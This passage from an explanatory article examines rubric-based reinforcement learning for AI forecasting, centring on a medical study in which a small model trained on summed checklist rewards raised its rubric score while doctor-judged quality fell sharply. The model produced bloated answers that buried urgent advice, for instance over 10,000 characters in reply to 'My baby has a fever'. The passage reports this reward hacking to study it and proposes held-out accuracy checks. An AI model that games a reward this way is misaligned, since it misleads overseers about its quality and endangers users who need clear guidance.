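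The results reported for EchoZ-1.0, the model trained this way, don't settle the matter. It led the leaderboard with 1034.2 Elo points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1032.2, but on the usual Elo scale, a two-point lead means winning about 50.3% of comparisons. Machine Heart also says EchoZ beat human traders' Brier scores on 63.2% of political questions, but in a sponsored press release, UniPat AI (2026) calls the same figure an "alignment rate".

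Even a true win rate can mislead, because a forecaster who said 95% whenever the market correctly said 90% would beat the market on nine questions in ten and still have a slightly worse average Brier score. UniPat AI also let five agents trade for a week, and four made money, but a week is too short to show skill.

### How higher rubric scores can mean worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a checklist is used as a training reward. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions. A judge model checked each criterion on a list separately, and the reward was the weighted sum. The researchers then measured how many of the detailed criteria in a medical benchmark the answers met. They also measured how well the answers met criteria, not used in training, that doctors had written about whether the response was right for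 that patient.

Training raised the first score from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut the second from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

When rubric scores are added up, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and it is much easier to produce. The researchers confirmed this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

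Halving the length limit did not solve the problem, and the doctors' score was still only 27.1. Combining the same criteria differently helped more. The score reached 34.9 when a group of criteria counted only if the answer met all of them, and 36.7 when the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score. A holistic grade therefore did better than a sum of itemised ones, though both remained far below the untrained model. The damage also depended on the subject, as a similar score fell in science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing.

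*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in 304 of 432 cases, judges who used the rubric preferred the rubric-trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

None of the four subjects in the medical study was forecasting. The closest forecasting result is that the plain search agent got worse after SEIPH training with PPO. It picked the right side on 88 of the 126 Polymarket questions before training and 82 after. That would fit the medical pattern if its rubric grades rose during training, but the paper doesn't report them, and the drop is small enough to be chance.

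Like other rubrics that add up criteria, SEIPH lets good marks elsewhere make up for a bad probability. A segment with no marks for probability and full marks for everything else scores 0.8, while one with full marks for probability and half marks for everything else scores 0.6. High marks can't offset a fatal error, but an unjustified probability of 95% doesn't count as one. The judge's instructions forbid rewarding length, but the agent's average output length on one benchmark still grew by 14% with PPO and 24% with GRPO.

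Forecasters have a safeguard that medical chatbots lack, because every question eventually resolves. A developer can train on rubric grades while checking Brier scores on separate questions, and stop if the grades rise while accuracy falls. If forecasts before and after training typically differ by 15 points, she needs about 265 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.02 rise in Brier score. She can also keep a second rubric out of the reward and use it only for diagnosis, since a rubric is more informative about a model that has never been rewarded for satisfying it. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) lists six yes-or-no items that could serve this purpose, including whether the reasoning links specific evidence to the outcome.
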